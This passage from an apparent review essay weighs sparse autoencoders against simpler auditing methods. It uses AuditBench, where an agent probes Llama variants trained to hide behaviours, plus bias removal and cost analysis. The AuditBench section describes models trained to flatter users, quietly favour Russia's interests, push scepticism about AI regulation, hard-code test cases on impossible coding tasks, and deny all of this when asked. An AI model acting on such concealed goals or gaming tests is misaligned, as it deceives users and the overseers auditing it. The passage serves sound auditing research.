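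People can't play such a game again once they know the answer, so it is hard to build on one game with four teams. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent that can start afresh every time. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which made 56 models.

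The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool. The agent therefore had the same number of guesses with every tool and put in roughly the same effort, but this doesn't count computation inside the tools.

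With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside the chat format, made no real difference when the agent used it without help. When a helper model wrote many varied text-completion prompts, success rose to 58.0%. Two other prompting tools with helpers reached 53.2% and 51.6%. The SAE helped little on any of the four types of model.

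The SAE helped on only one model, which expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The active latents included some for AI governance and for criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. An improvement that large would rarely happen by chance on a given model, but it is more likely to appear at least once across 56 models, so this case is weaker evidence than it would be if only one model had been tested. The relevance of the latents makes a real effect more likely. Even on this model, text completion and prefilling (which forces the first words of an answer) each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with a helper.

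The SAE sometimes gave the agent useful evidence that it didn't use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given test cases. Its active latents included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A more capable agent or an experienced person might have investigated that latent.

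The SAE tool was also less flexible than the best tools. It reported the latents active on 50 fixed, generic prompts, while the helpers wrote new prompts and could follow the agent's suggestions. A latent for Russian interests is unlikely to become active if no prompt touches on foreign policy. The comparison would be fairer if the agent could choose which texts to run the SAE on.

The dictionary may also have had gaps. Sheshadri and colleagues used SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B from the same public source, and at the same layer, as Jiang and colleagues, who found descriptions for 61,521 of the 65,536 latents. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the other 4,015 may be missing because Goodfire, the company behind the SAE, removed many latents for harmful concepts. Those are the latents an auditor would want.

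However, the researchers refined the SAE tool by filtering out tokens whose active latents had no common theme, and they improved this and other tools on 12 of the 56 models. The SAE tool got its best result on one of those 12, the model that was sceptical about regulation, so neither that result nor the other tools' results on that model come from fresh data.

### Removing a cue that nobody can isolate

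Another supposed success for SAEs was SHIFT, which Marks and his co-authors used to remove gender cues from a classifier of professions in a task called Bias in Bios. Deleting gendered words from the task's short biographies also did well.

If the task was to discover that the classifier used gender, the SAE helped little, and Marks isn't sure that interpretability helps with that part. He replies that SHIFT is meant for the next step, removing the classifier's reliance on gender. If gender and profession always go together in the training data, the labels can't determine which of the two a classifier should use. With an SAE, a person can read the latents' descriptions, recognise the ones for gender and switch them off, even without any examples of female professors.

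Deleting words doesn't need such examples either, but it works only because much of the information about gender is in words that anyone can list, such as "she" and "his". Marks is thinking of harder cases, where a model might tell people either what it takes to be true or what they already believe. If people's beliefs are usually correct, these could be hard to separate with data, and no list of words would help. The only other method he knows of that could work under such conditions is a concept bottleneck network, a classifier that has to base its predictions on named concepts.

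Marks's case for SAEs therefore doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between known and unknown concepts. Gender is a known concept, but the data that would isolate it is missing. He thinks only about 35% of interpretability's expected value lies in discovering problems that nobody anticipated, and that most of it lies in cases like this one. So far, though, the argument is mostly conceptual. He admits that the success of word deletion makes him less confident that SHIFT would work on a more complicated cue. A convincing test would need a cue that people can recognise in a list of latents but can't remove by editing the text.

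### Who pays for the dictionary?

Even when a baseline can make the same discovery, using an SAE may take less work. Neuronpedia already has descriptions of the latents in many public SAEs, with examples of text that activates them. To interpret a dense probe in the same way, Kantamneni and colleagues had to run it over a body of text themselves. They consider this a practical advantage of SAEs.

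The descriptions of latents sometimes need rewriting. Jiang and colleagues describe a latent by showing a language model ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't. In their model comparisons, they rewrote the top 200 descriptions because some might have been bad. That is only 0.3% of the 61,521 they had, so most of the saving remained.

They found that language-model methods use two to eight times as many tokens as the SAE method. That count includes the new descriptions but not the SAE's training, because they used an existing SAE. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) says that a public SAE's original training can be seen as the step that generates the hypotheses. On that view, much of the search happened before anyone opened the dataset, and a comparison that counts only later work leaves it out.

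How much this matters depends on how often people use the SAE. If training and describing it costs $T$, and each comparison costs $c_{\text{LM}}$ with a language model and $c_{\text{SAE}}$ with the SAE, the SAE pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{T}{c_{\text{LM}} - c_{\text{SAE}}}$$

comparisons. Suppose that $T$ is $20,000 and that a comparison costs $10 with the SAE. If the language model costs eight times as much, the SAE breaks even after about 290 comparisons. If it costs twice as much, that takes 2,000. These amounts are invented, but they show why the same SAE can be a bargain for a large community of users and a waste of money for a single project that has to train it.

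Movva and colleagues avoid most of this problem, because an SAE on text embeddings is small enough to train for each dataset. They report that their method is over ten times faster and cheaper than recent language-model methods, and costs about the same as BERTopic. One pass through the SAE gives every latent's activation on a text, while a language model needs a separate call for each concept it checks, so checking 1,000 concepts on 10,000 texts would take ten million calls.

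The upfront cost of training an SAE matters more when the aim is to study a model's internal workings than when it is to analyse text, because one reader model and its SAE can be used on text from any source. Smith and colleagues point out that an SAE for a model like Gemma 2 could help to check a dataset before someone trains a larger model on it. An auditor who wants to look inside a new model may have to train a new SAE first, but could use a language model to question it immediately. In the discussion of their post, a researcher who still thought SAEs could be useful for generating hypotheses gave this as one reason to doubt that they were the best method for it. Smith and colleagues would like to see much cheaper SAEs, even at some loss of quality, or other ways of finding similar clusters. *AuditBench* avoided the expense because its 56 models were all variants of one that already had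 an SAE. That SAE was trained before the hidden behaviours were added, so it may have no latents for whatever the extra training introduced.
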